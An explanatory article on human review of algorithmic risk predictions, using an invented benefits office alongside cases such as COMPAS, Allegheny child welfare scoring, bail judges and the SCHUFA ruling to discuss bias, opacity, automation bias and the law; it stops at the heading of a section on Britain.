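# Human review of AI predictions as a safeguard against bias and opacity

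## Predictions, bias, opacity and the human reviewer

In human review of AI predictions, a statistical model estimates something about a person, and another person reads the estimate and decides what to do. Judges read estimates of whether a defendant will be arrested again, child protection hotline workers read estimates of whether a child will end up in foster care, and lenders read estimates of whether a borrower will default. Under many laws and policies, the reviewer is also supposed to correct the model's bias and make up for the fact that few people can tell how the model produced its estimate. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard, but warns that adding a person does not by itself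 improve the outcome.

The hope that human review will guard against bias and opacity rests partly on what people expect of a human decision-maker. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, people tend to assume that a human will weigh individual circumstances, listen to objections, explain the decision and answer for it afterwards. A reviewer's ability to do any of this depends on what the prediction means and what the reviewer knows about it.

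### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a city office pays housing support, and its staff worry about claims with errors in them, such as a wrong rent, undeclared earnings or a child who has moved out. The office holds records of 50,000 past claims that staff checked, each with details of the household and whether the checker found an error. A contractor fits a model to these records by having a computer search for the combinations of details that went with errors. The resulting formula turns the details of a new claim into a number.

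Dana, a childminder whose income changes every month, files a claim, and the model gives it a score of 60, meaning that about 60 in 100 past claims with similar details contained an error. That score is the *prediction*, the model's output about one case. The office has set a cut-off of 40. The screen shows "hold payment and investigate" for scores above the cut-off and "pay" for scores below it. This suggested decision is the *recommendation*. Tomas, the official at the screen, is the *reviewer* because he can accept or reject the recommendation before it takes effect. If he pays Dana anyway, that is an *override*.

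The cut-off is easy to overlook. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, treat the step from a probability to a yes or no as a separate choice that somebody makes after the model is finished. The office cannot learn from the 50,000 records that a 41 per cent chance of error justifies holding someone's rent money and a 39 per cent chance does not.

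Call workers on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes their tool, which condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into one risk score. Guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. Workers also hear the caller, which gives them *private information*, meaning facts about the case that the reviewer has and the model lacks.

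The scale on which a tool shows its prediction can mislead. *Better Together?* (2025) examines a similar tool in another county, which predicts whether child protection services will remove a child from home within two years of a report and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability below 0.5 per cent, a score of 15 to 14 per cent and a score of 20 to 48 per cent, so even a child with the highest score is slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed. The workers knew that the probability did not rise in proportion to the score, but they appear to have discussed only the score in their meetings.

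### How bias enters

*Bias* here means that a model's or a person's errors or decisions differ systematically between groups in a way that the purpose of the decision does not justify. It can enter the benefits office's work in at least three ways, which need different fixes.

The records may contain too few people like Dana. Suppose self-employed people could not claim until last year, so nearly all of the 50,000 claims came from employees with one monthly payslip. The formula's numbers for childminders would then be based on a handful of cases. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias. They point out that a proportional sample does not fix it, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population makes up only 5 per cent of the sample, which may still be too few people to learn from. The office also knows about errors only in claims that somebody checked, which is one form of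 the selective labels problem.

Even plentiful records can measure the wrong thing. The office wants to predict errors, but its files show only the errors that checkers found. If checkers examined claims from one housing estate closely and approved the rest with little scrutiny, the estate will show more errors even if its true error rate is no higher, and a model fitted to those records will send checkers back there. A recorded outcome used in place of the one people care about is called a *proxy*. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) review the best-known cases in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers of court tools use re-arrest, and where police arrest one group more readily than another, the tool predicts who will be arrested rather than who will offend. Child protection tools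 use removal from home in place of maltreatment, although removal is itself the agency's decision. Developers of the Allegheny tool defended that proxy by checking the score against later hospital visits for injury. This is a sensible test because hospitals record injuries independently of the agency, but a link that holds on average may be weaker for some families than for others.

The closest real counterpart to the invented office is Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to flag fraudulent claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. Coston (2026) recounts in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the department's model used any inaccuracy in a claim as the outcome, and so grouped people who lied with people who misread the form.

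Adding data can help when a model has seen too few examples of a group, but not when the labels it learns from are biased. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and adding pictures of women improves it. The other has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable. Adding more women's files doesn't change this, because the files record suitability as rated by human assessors, and those ratings were biased.

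A subtler version of the proxy problem arises because past outcomes depended on past decisions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that risk under those decisions can differ from risk under a new one. Suppose Tomas's predecessors always telephoned claimants who had left out a payslip and sorted the matter out on the spot. Those claims ended up without errors, so the model scores a missing payslip as harmless. If the office now relies on the score and stops telephoning, the errors come back. Coston and colleagues describe the same problem in child protection, where a model that ignores the effect of past investigations will tend to screen out the families whom an investigation would have helped.

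The cut-off is the third way bias can enter, even if the data are representative and the record is accurate. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gives only two scores, 60 and 10, and that both are exactly right for claimants with irregular earnings and for those with steady ones.

| | Irregular earnings | Steady earnings |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that contain an error | 300 | 150 |
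| Score 60: office holds payment | 400 (240 with an error) | 100 (60 with an error) |
| Score 10: office pays | 600 (60 with an error) | 900 (90 with an error) |
| Correct claims that the office holds | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
| Erroneous claims that the office pays | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

A score of 60 means the same thing in both columns. Yet a person with irregular earnings who filled in the form correctly is almost five times as likely to have the payment held. The share of correct claims that the office holds is the *false positive rate*, and the share of erroneous claims that it pays is the *false negative rate*. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties them together:

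FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's *base rate*, the share of its claims that contain an error, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of held claims that contain one. For irregular earners the equation gives 0.30/0.70 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.80, or 0.23, as in the table. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the two error rates cannot both be the same across the groups. Moving the cut-off does not help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a score for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent and finds a gap between them at every shared threshold.

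Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants. ProPublica journalists had shown that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent among black defendants and 39 per cent among white ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, which holds unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof covers human scorers as well as machines, so handing the scoring to Tomas would not remove the conflict.

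People disagree about whether the gap counts as bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that unequal false positive rates can be a misleading sign of unfairness, because they depend on how risk is distributed in each group. One can even equalise the rates by making the predictions for one group barely better than guesswork, which does not help that group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ties the answer to how the prediction is used. False positives matter most when the result is detention, while false negatives may matter most when the result is only a second look. By that reasoning, the 23 per cent is serious if a hold stops someone's rent for six weeks and minor if it means a telephone call. Either way, an instruction to Tomas to "correct bias" is incomplete until somebody tells him which difference to remove.

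### Opacity

*Opacity* means that the reviewer or the person affected cannot know how a prediction was made. Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms in *How the machine thinks*. The contractor may treat the formula as a trade secret. The office may have the whole formula, but Tomas may lack the training to read it. Or the formula may combine so many details in so many ways that even a trained statistician with full access could not explain in plain terms why Dana scored 60. People often call all three a "black box", but their remedies have little in common. A disclosure rule addresses secrecy, and a course in statistics addresses lack of training. Neither helps much with complexity, for which the office would need a simpler model or some added explanation of what drove the score.

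A human reviewer can only partly make up for opacity, by explaining his own decision. For example, Tomas could tell Dana that he held the payment because the bank statements show earnings that the form does not, and Dana could check and dispute that reason. If his only reason is the score, he has no further explanation to give. The In-Mind article illustrates this problem with an invented hospital where patients trust a diagnosis more because they assume the doctor can explain it, although the doctor cannot explain it either.

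### Reading a prediction

To interpret a score of 60, Tomas has to know what outcome the model predicts. Coston and colleagues suggest that agencies imagine an oracle who can answer anything about the future, write down what they would ask it, and compare that question with the outcome in their data. Tomas would ask whether Dana's claim is wrong. The outcome in the model's data is whether a checker, working under the old routine, recorded an error of any size, which might include a transposed digit in the postcode.

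The reviewer also needs to know which years and districts the records cover, and which claims the records omit because the files were incomplete. If the rules on childcare income changed in January and the records end in December, the score reflects rules that no longer apply.

Out of 100 claims like Dana's that score 60, 40 contain no error, so the score does not show that hers does. The model's overall error rate is a poor substitute for the rate among similar claims, because a model can do well overall and badly for childminders.

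Tomas still has to judge whether Dana's claim differs from the ones behind the formula in a way that affects the outcome. If Dana attached a letter from an accountant, which the model has no field for, that is a reason to depart from the score. A general feeling that Dana is honest is a weaker reason, because Tomas may have that feeling more often about some kinds of people than others, which would add a reviewer's bias to the model's.

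### Case review, monitoring and audit

"A human in the loop" can refer to different jobs. In *case review*, nothing happens to Dana until Tomas has reviewed the claim and decided. In *monitoring*, the system holds and pays claims on its own while a supervisor watches its decisions and can stop the system or pull out a claim. In an *audit*, a team reviews many past decisions, compares them across groups, and can ask for a different cut-off or a new model.

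In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight broadly as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they divide it into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, and covers both Tomas and the supervisor. Systemic oversight works largely on aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and leads to changes in the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. One person can work in more than one layer. For example, a radiologist who corrects a report for one patient may also tell the developers that the mistake keeps recurring.

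Bias such as the gap between 23 and 5 per cent is visible only across hundreds of claims, so even a careful review of Dana's file will not reveal it. An audit can find it, but too late to help Dana, whose rent fell due in the meantime. Review is also limited by which claims the office sends to Tomas. If he receives only those that the system recommends holding, he can release some of the 200 correct ones, but he never sees the 150 erroneous claims that the system pays.

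### Too much reliance and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that separates these two kinds of mistake. Tomas makes a commission error if he holds Dana's payment because the screen recommends it, even though he has the accountant's letter in front of him. He makes an omission error if he pays an obviously contradictory claim because no warning came up. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the idea is older than machine learning and came out of work on settings such as aviation. The EU's AI Act now mentions it by name. The EDPS concludes that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

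The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, a term that *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces to a 2015 paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. It means unwarranted distrust, where a person rejects an algorithm's advice even though the algorithm does better than human judgement, so rejecting a bad model's advice does not count.

Both terms describe causes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses *over-reliance* for the behaviour of accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* for rejecting correct advice. Under the definition it adopts, appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. This is a demanding standard. In a hypothetical example from the In-Mind article, a diagnostic tool is right 90 per cent of the time and doctors are right 80 per cent of the time, which raises the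 question of how often the doctors would spot the tool's mistakes.

In the table, 300 of the 500 claims that the system recommends holding contain an error. If Tomas accepts every recommendation, he wrongly holds 200 payments. If he instead overrides half of them but has no real way to tell good claims from bad, on average he wrongly holds 100 payments and wrongly makes 150, so his mistakes rise from 200 to 250. An office that counted his overrides would think he was vigilant. To find out whether the overrides helped, it would have to learn which of the released claims contained errors.

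## When a human reviewer can improve on a prediction

Tomas can reverse any of the model's recommendations. A reversal could release Dana's money, or it could hold back rent money from someone whose claim the model scored correctly. People who want a reviewer usually expect more good reversals than bad ones, but some of their reasons for wanting one don't depend on that.

### The arguments for review

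Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), researchers at KU Leuven, gather the main arguments in an article called *Better Together?*, the same title as the study of child protection scores. One argument is that people can catch a system's errors and bias. In migration control, for instance, software searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. Its output is only a probability, so police officers review the analysis before deciding whether to investigate a traveller further.

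Another argument for human review concerns legal responsibility. The law makes people liable partly to compensate victims and partly to make others careful, but a model can't pay compensation or be deterred by the prospect of paying it. If a doctor reviews and confirms a computer's diagnosis, a patient who then gets the wrong treatment can hold the doctor to account. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the hospital and the developer are also legal persons, and in principle the patient could seek compensation from them whether or not a doctor had reviewed the diagnosis.

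The remaining argument is that a human reviewer can respond with empathy to a person's circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a student who keeps getting poor marks. A teacher who talks to the student might discover a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health problem or siblings who need care at home, and offer a later deadline or a different form of assessment.

Of the three arguments, only the one about errors and bias concerns accuracy. The teacher corrects no mistake, since the marks were right, and the doctor gives the patient someone to blame but may not catch any wrong diagnoses. An experiment that measures how many errors reviewers catch therefore tests the argument about errors and bias but provides little evidence about the other two.

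Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human reviewer to fill, including slowing a process down and preserving a job. They complain that policymakers rarely say which one they want. They also split correction into three tasks: fixing a factual error, offsetting a bias that the data accurately reflect, and adjusting a sound general prediction to an unusual case. In their example of the third task, a tool estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions.

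Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence that human review can correct plain errors. Its MIDAS system accused people of fraud and began to take their wages and tax refunds without any staff involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer took part. The staff may have handled different kinds of case, however, and 44 per cent is still far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud.

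### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) takes the argument from circumstances further and argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice. This is Binns's term for the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Many people who want human judgement appeal to this idea.

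A model cannot meet this demand because it gives the same score to any two claimants with the same entries on the form. The contractor could add fields to divide the claimants into smaller groups, but the formula, however accurate it became, would still score Dana by what happened to other people who resemble her on paper. Tomas can consider a fact that nobody thought to make a field for.

Tomas may also be generalising when he judges. He believes the accountant's letter because such letters have usually been reliable. But he can notice that a generalisation fits this case badly and say why, and that may be enough for the argument.

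Individual justice is also in tension with consistency. If Tomas forgives a late form because the claimant's mother had just died, but his colleague does not, two claimants in the same position get different treatment. Binns recognises this tension with consistency and non-discrimination, and adds that providing human judgement unevenly can itself be unfair, as when some people get a careful hearing and others get only a score.

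Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, an essay that discusses students' appeals against grades set by an algorithm, argues that individual appeals may increase the total number of errors and will tend to favour the better-off. The essay prefers the complaint that the algorithm fails systematically and that everyone it ranks is entitled to a well-calibrated instrument. Addressing that complaint requires someone to test the algorithm rather than a reviewer for each case.

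### Combined weaknesses and misplaced blame

Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. Crootof and colleagues use the name for a trap that policymakers fall into when they pair rigid software with a flexible person and expect to get the strengths of both, because each changes how the other works. The person may slow the software down and bring back the inconsistency it was meant to remove, while the pace of the software leaves the person no time to make an informed decision. Tomas could delay every claim by a week and treat similar claimants differently, and still not read the accountant's letter because he has 200 claims a day on his screen.

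Two further problems on their list are hard to eliminate through better design. People lose skills they stop practising. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to check a system that an agency adopted because it was supposed to do better than they did.

The argument from responsibility also has a difficulty, because the person who gets blamed may have had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

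One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and its other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers reported "human error". Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false readings in a room that other people had designed. Crootof and colleagues add the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, which killed 346 people. Boeing first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a flaw in the flight-control software. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the software, which left pilots' training materials without adequate information.

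Reviewing a benefits claim is less dangerous than operating a reactor or an aircraft, and the reviewer usually has more than a few seconds, but reviewers can still be blamed for failures they cannot control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) analyses human review in general and finds that it is prone to failures which the human often cannot control. If the office gives Tomas forty seconds per claim and no access to bank statements, making him liable for mistakes will not deter the manager who set that time limit. Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that requiring human oversight can even lend legitimacy to a faulty algorithm.

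### How good the reviewer has to be

Whether review improves accuracy depends on three quantities. Suppose that a yes-or-no recommendation is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and overturns a share *f* of the right ones. Accuracy after review is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

and this is higher than *a* only if

(1 − a)c > af

The left side of the inequality is the errors that the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors that the reviewer adds.

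A reviewer who corrects many of a model's errors can still lower accuracy by overturning correct recommendations. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of its errors fixes 40. If the same reviewer also overturns 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, that adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 per cent. If the reviewer overturns only 2 per cent of them, that adds 18 errors, and accuracy rises to 92.2 per cent. No one would notice this difference of 27 cases in 900 by watching the reviewer work.

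The condition means that more than half of the overrides have to be right. In the first case 40 of 85 are, and in the second 40 of 58.

The condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. The limits below are for a reviewer who always corrects 40 per cent of the errors.

| Accuracy of the model | Errors per 1,000 | Largest share of correct outputs that the reviewer can overturn before accuracy falls |
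|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 17% |
| 90% | 100 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.4% |

A high correction rate does not guarantee that review improves accuracy, because it leaves out the correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. Suppose that Tomas ignores the model's output and decides every claim himself, that he is right 80 per cent of the time, and that his mistakes are unrelated to the model's. He then corrects 80 per cent of the model's errors, but he also overturns 20 per cent of its correct outputs, and accuracy drops from 90 to 80 per cent.

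In practice, Tomas's mistakes are probably related to the model's. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many laboratory experiments use simulated advice, with accuracy and agreement set in advance, whereas the decisions of real AI systems are partly correlated with human decisions. A confusing form may mislead both Tomas and a model that learned from his predecessors' checks. He will then agree with the model where it is wrong, so experiments with simulated advice may overstate how often he would correct it.

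The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 corrected errors were wrongly held rent payments and the 45 new ones were small overpayments, many people would think the review worthwhile even though accuracy fell. But somebody has to make that judgement openly and weight the two kinds of error. Otherwise the office can defend any result by saying that the errors it removed were the important ones.

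### What review does to a gap between groups

A reviewer can remove many errors without changing the bias. For example, a model might wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 honest claimants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B.

| Honest claimants whom the office still wrongly flags | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Reviewer clears 30% in both groups | 70 | 140 | 2.0 |
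| Reviewer clears 50% in A and 20% in B | 50 | 160 | 3.2 |
| Reviewer clears 30% in A and 65% in B | 70 | 70 | 1.0 |

A reviewer who clears 30 per cent of the wrong flags in each group spares 90 people a false accusation, but people in group B are still twice as likely to face one. To close the gap while clearing 30 per cent in group A, the reviewer would have to clear 65 per cent in group B, and would need to know that wrong flags are more common there.

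If the reviewer clears 50 per cent of the wrong flags in group A and 20 per cent in group B, the gap between the groups widens. This can happen without prejudice, since employees may be able to settle a query with one payslip while childminders have to find many receipts. Total wrong flags fall from 300 to 210 whether the reviewer clears 30 per cent in both groups or 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, so an office that tracks only the total would see the same improvement in both cases.

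Tomas cannot see any of this in a single file, and even a perfect tally of the files on his desk could mislead him. In the benefits office's figures, 40 out of every 100 held claims are correct, both for people with irregular earnings and for people with steady ones. He would find the same proportion of mistakes in each group and could reasonably conclude that the model treats them alike. To find the gap between 23 and 5 per cent, somebody has to divide the number of correct claims held in each group by all the correct claims in that group. Most correct claims never reach Tomas because the system pays them.

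Corrêa and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar predictions, from group fairness, where groups get proportionally similar results. Tomas can partly check individual fairness by comparing two files, but he needs the office's totals to check group fairness.

Tomas also does not see the 150 erroneous claims that the system pays, so even with flawless judgement he can correct at most 200 of its 350 mistakes, or 57 per cent. Those 150 mistakes cost the office money. When a flag leads to something people want, such as an early medical appointment, the model's omissions harm the people it wrongly leaves out, and a reviewer who looks only at flagged cases cannot help them. A simple remedy is to mix a random sample of unflagged cases into the reviewer's pile without marking them.

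### Private information

The best reason to expect good overrides is that the reviewer has private information. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes how this works for American bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The algorithm computes a score from recorded facts, X, such as age at first arrest and number of prior arrests, and recommends release if the score is at or below a cut-off. The judge sees the score, the recommendation and X, and also has private information, V. The judge uses all of this to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and releases the defendant if the estimate is below a personal threshold.

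Information counts as private if the algorithm does not use it, even if it is not secret. In the city that Angelova and colleagues study, much of this information appears on the same report as the score, including a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's address, race and gender. In about a tenth of cases, a pretrial officer also notes an aggravating factor that the algorithm has not considered.

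Private information can make the judge's estimate better or worse. It includes aggravating factors, which may predict misconduct, and the defendant's looks, which may not. Angelova and colleagues also count the result of the local football team's last game, which does not predict misconduct. With facts the algorithm also uses, the judge may give too much weight to one it has already counted, or may do better than the algorithm, because many bail algorithms are deliberately crude.

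Some judges disagree with an algorithm's recommendation just because they want to release more people, so a disagreement does not show that the judge predicts differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm would release 70 of 100 defendants, and 10 per cent of those would get into trouble. A judge releases 80, and 12 per cent of them do. Releasing ten more people means accepting riskier ones, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Angelova and colleagues therefore move the algorithm's cut-off until it also releases 80, and then compare the rates. If the algorithm's rate is now 12 per cent as well, the judge is more lenient but no less accurate. If it is 14 per cent, the judge's private information is probably helping, and if it is 11 per cent, the judge would have done better to follow the algorithm's ranking. On this test, 90 per cent of the judges in the city did worse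 than the algorithm.

The test assumes that a judge should consider only the risk of misconduct. The law in that city limits bail decisions to that risk. At sentencing, judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once, and Angelova and colleagues accept that their method fits such decisions poorly. It may also fit Tomas's decisions poorly. If he pays Dana because a hold would make her lose the flat, even though he thinks her claim is probably wrong, the test counts his decision as a mistake, but a defender of individual justice might say that the office employs him to make such decisions.

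### Human alone, model alone and both together

To find out whether review works, an agency needs to compare three ways of making the same decisions: a human alone, a model alone, and a human who sees the model's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) develop statistical methods for this comparison in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

Suppose that officials alone are right 80 per cent of the time, the model alone 90 per cent, and officials with the model 86 per cent. The combination is six points more accurate than officials alone but four points less accurate than the model alone, so a supplier advertising the gain and a critic of human review complaining about the loss would both be right. Something like this seems to be common in face matching, where people judge whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related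 factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that people with AI help did not beat the AI's own accuracy in any of them. An agency may still prefer the 86 per cent because it wants a person to answer for each decision, but it should know that this choice lowers accuracy by four points. It should also make the comparison separately for each group, because overall accuracy can easily stay the same while the gap between groups widens.

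Developers usually report a model's accuracy on its own, which does not predict how well a human reviewer and the model will perform together. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, stress that a tool affects patients or claimants only through what the person using it does, and that people change with practice. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with this.

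A single trial result can combine several effects. The *immediate effect* is the change in Tomas's decisions when he first sees scores. The *habituation effect* is the further change after he has used them on every claim for months, and the two add up to the overall effect of introducing the tool. If scores improve his accuracy by five points at first, and he then grows careless and loses seven, an office relying on a one-day experiment would adopt a tool that leaves it two points worse off. The *skilling effect* is the difference between his unaided decisions after months with the tool and those of someone who never had it. It matters for the "human alone" baseline, because an official who has relied on scores for a year and loses them for an afternoon is a poor stand-in for one who never had them.

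### The selective labels problem

All of these comparisons require knowing which decisions were right, which is often impossible because an agency sees an outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. This is the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it as a student consultant for a company that made very small loans. Loan officers had decided all the past applications. The company could check whether the model was right to refuse a loan that an officer had approved, because it could look up whether the borrower repaid. It could not check whether the model was right to approve a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made.

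Human reviewers are useful when they know something the file doesn't contain, but that private information also makes their value hard to measure. Lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and approved applicants with the same files may differ from them in ways only the loan officer knew. If an officer approved one of two shopkeepers with identical files after a reassuring conversation, the approved shopkeeper's repayments are little evidence of whether the other would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker knows more than the file contains. Its exact estimates assume that, among people with the same recorded details, approval decisions are unrelated to the outcomes those people would have.

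Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid part of the problem by deciding at random which cases come with a recommendation, while a human still makes every decision. In an invented loan trial, officers without the model decide 1,000 applications and approve 600, of which 540 borrowers repay and 60 default. Officers with the model decide another 1,000 and approve 650, of which 588 repay and 62 default. The mistakes in each group are the defaults plus the refused applicants who would have repaid, and nobody can count the latter. But because the applications were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay. If that number is 800, the officers alone made 60 + 260 = 320 mistakes and the officers with the model made 62 + 212 = 274. If it is 900, the figures are 420 and 374. The difference is 46 either way, so the trial can show whether the model reduced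 mistakes even though the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown.

For this to hold, the recommendation must affect the outcome only through the decision. If a judge reads the score out to the defendant, hearing it may change what the defendant does next, in which case the calculation no longer works.

The model alone is harder to assess because it made no decisions in the trial. Suppose it would have approved 120 of the 400 applicants whom the officers alone refused. On these applicants, the model would make 120 fewer mistakes than the officers if all of them would have repaid, and 120 more if all would have defaulted. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the outcomes from both groups, which only partly narrows this range of 240 mistakes per 1,000 applications. They can compare a human with and without the model fairly precisely, but they can often give only a range for how much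 adding a human to the model helps or hurts. The second comparison matters more to anyone who relies on review as a safeguard.

Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with detained defendants. When they assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in detention, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. They narrowed this range by relying on the city's roughly random assignment of judges to defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, a strict judge might release 70 per cent and a lenient one 95 per cent. Because the two see similar people, the change in misconduct from strict judges to lenient ones indicates what would happen if a judge released everybody. This requires extrapolating to the last few per cent, whom even the most lenient judge would not release. They tried several methods of extrapolation and got similar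 answers, which is reassuring, but the outcomes for those defendants are still missing.

Courts can hardly release defendants at random to find out who would return to court. But the benefits office can have staff check a few hundred randomly chosen paid claims, including some that Tomas released against the recommendation. The office could then estimate how many errors the model misses and judge whether Tomas's overrides are sound.

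## What laws require of the human reviewer

Most laws on human review require a person to take part in the decision but do not address whether that person improves it. The law seldom requires an agency to check whether its reviewers' overrides are sound. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world that set out what people should do when public bodies use algorithms. None required an agency to test beforehand how well its staff and the algorithm work together.

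Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern controversial American risk tools for courts and child protection. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, because an agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone to click "accept". Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic articles and news stories, and looked specifically for papers on the American tools, so the counts don't reliably show how common each approach is.

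None of the seven defines "meaningful". Together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's output. Tomas could meet all these requirements and still overturn more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

### Supported by a machine or decided by it

The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a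 contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Tomas could therefore review Dana's claim before or after the system acts on it. If he decides before anything happens to her, Article 22 does not apply. Alternatively, the system may hold her payment by itself, and Tomas may look at the claim again if she asks. Green has little faith in review on request. Dana would have to know about the right and have the means to use it, and her rent would already be late by then.

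Taken literally, "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, since any human contribution takes a decision outside it. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed another way around the rule, in which one company computes the score and another announces the decision. The ruling is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency.

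A lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

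The CJEU disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though someone else refuses the loan. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given her one, because it did not know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the organisation whether or not anyone invokes it.

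It is less clear what SCHUFA means for an office that runs its own model. The court was worried about a gap between two companies, and there is no such gap if the office both computes Dana's score and holds her money. A judge would more likely ask directly whether Tomas had a real part in the decision. The ruling also sets no percentage for "strongly", and a percentage would be a bad test. If a model is right 98 times in 100 and Tomas never makes a mistake, he overrides it twice, so his record looks much like that of a colleague who accepts every result without reading anything. Yet Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. A reviewer who took that seriously might occasionally override the model just to show that he was checking the cases.

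### Britain's test

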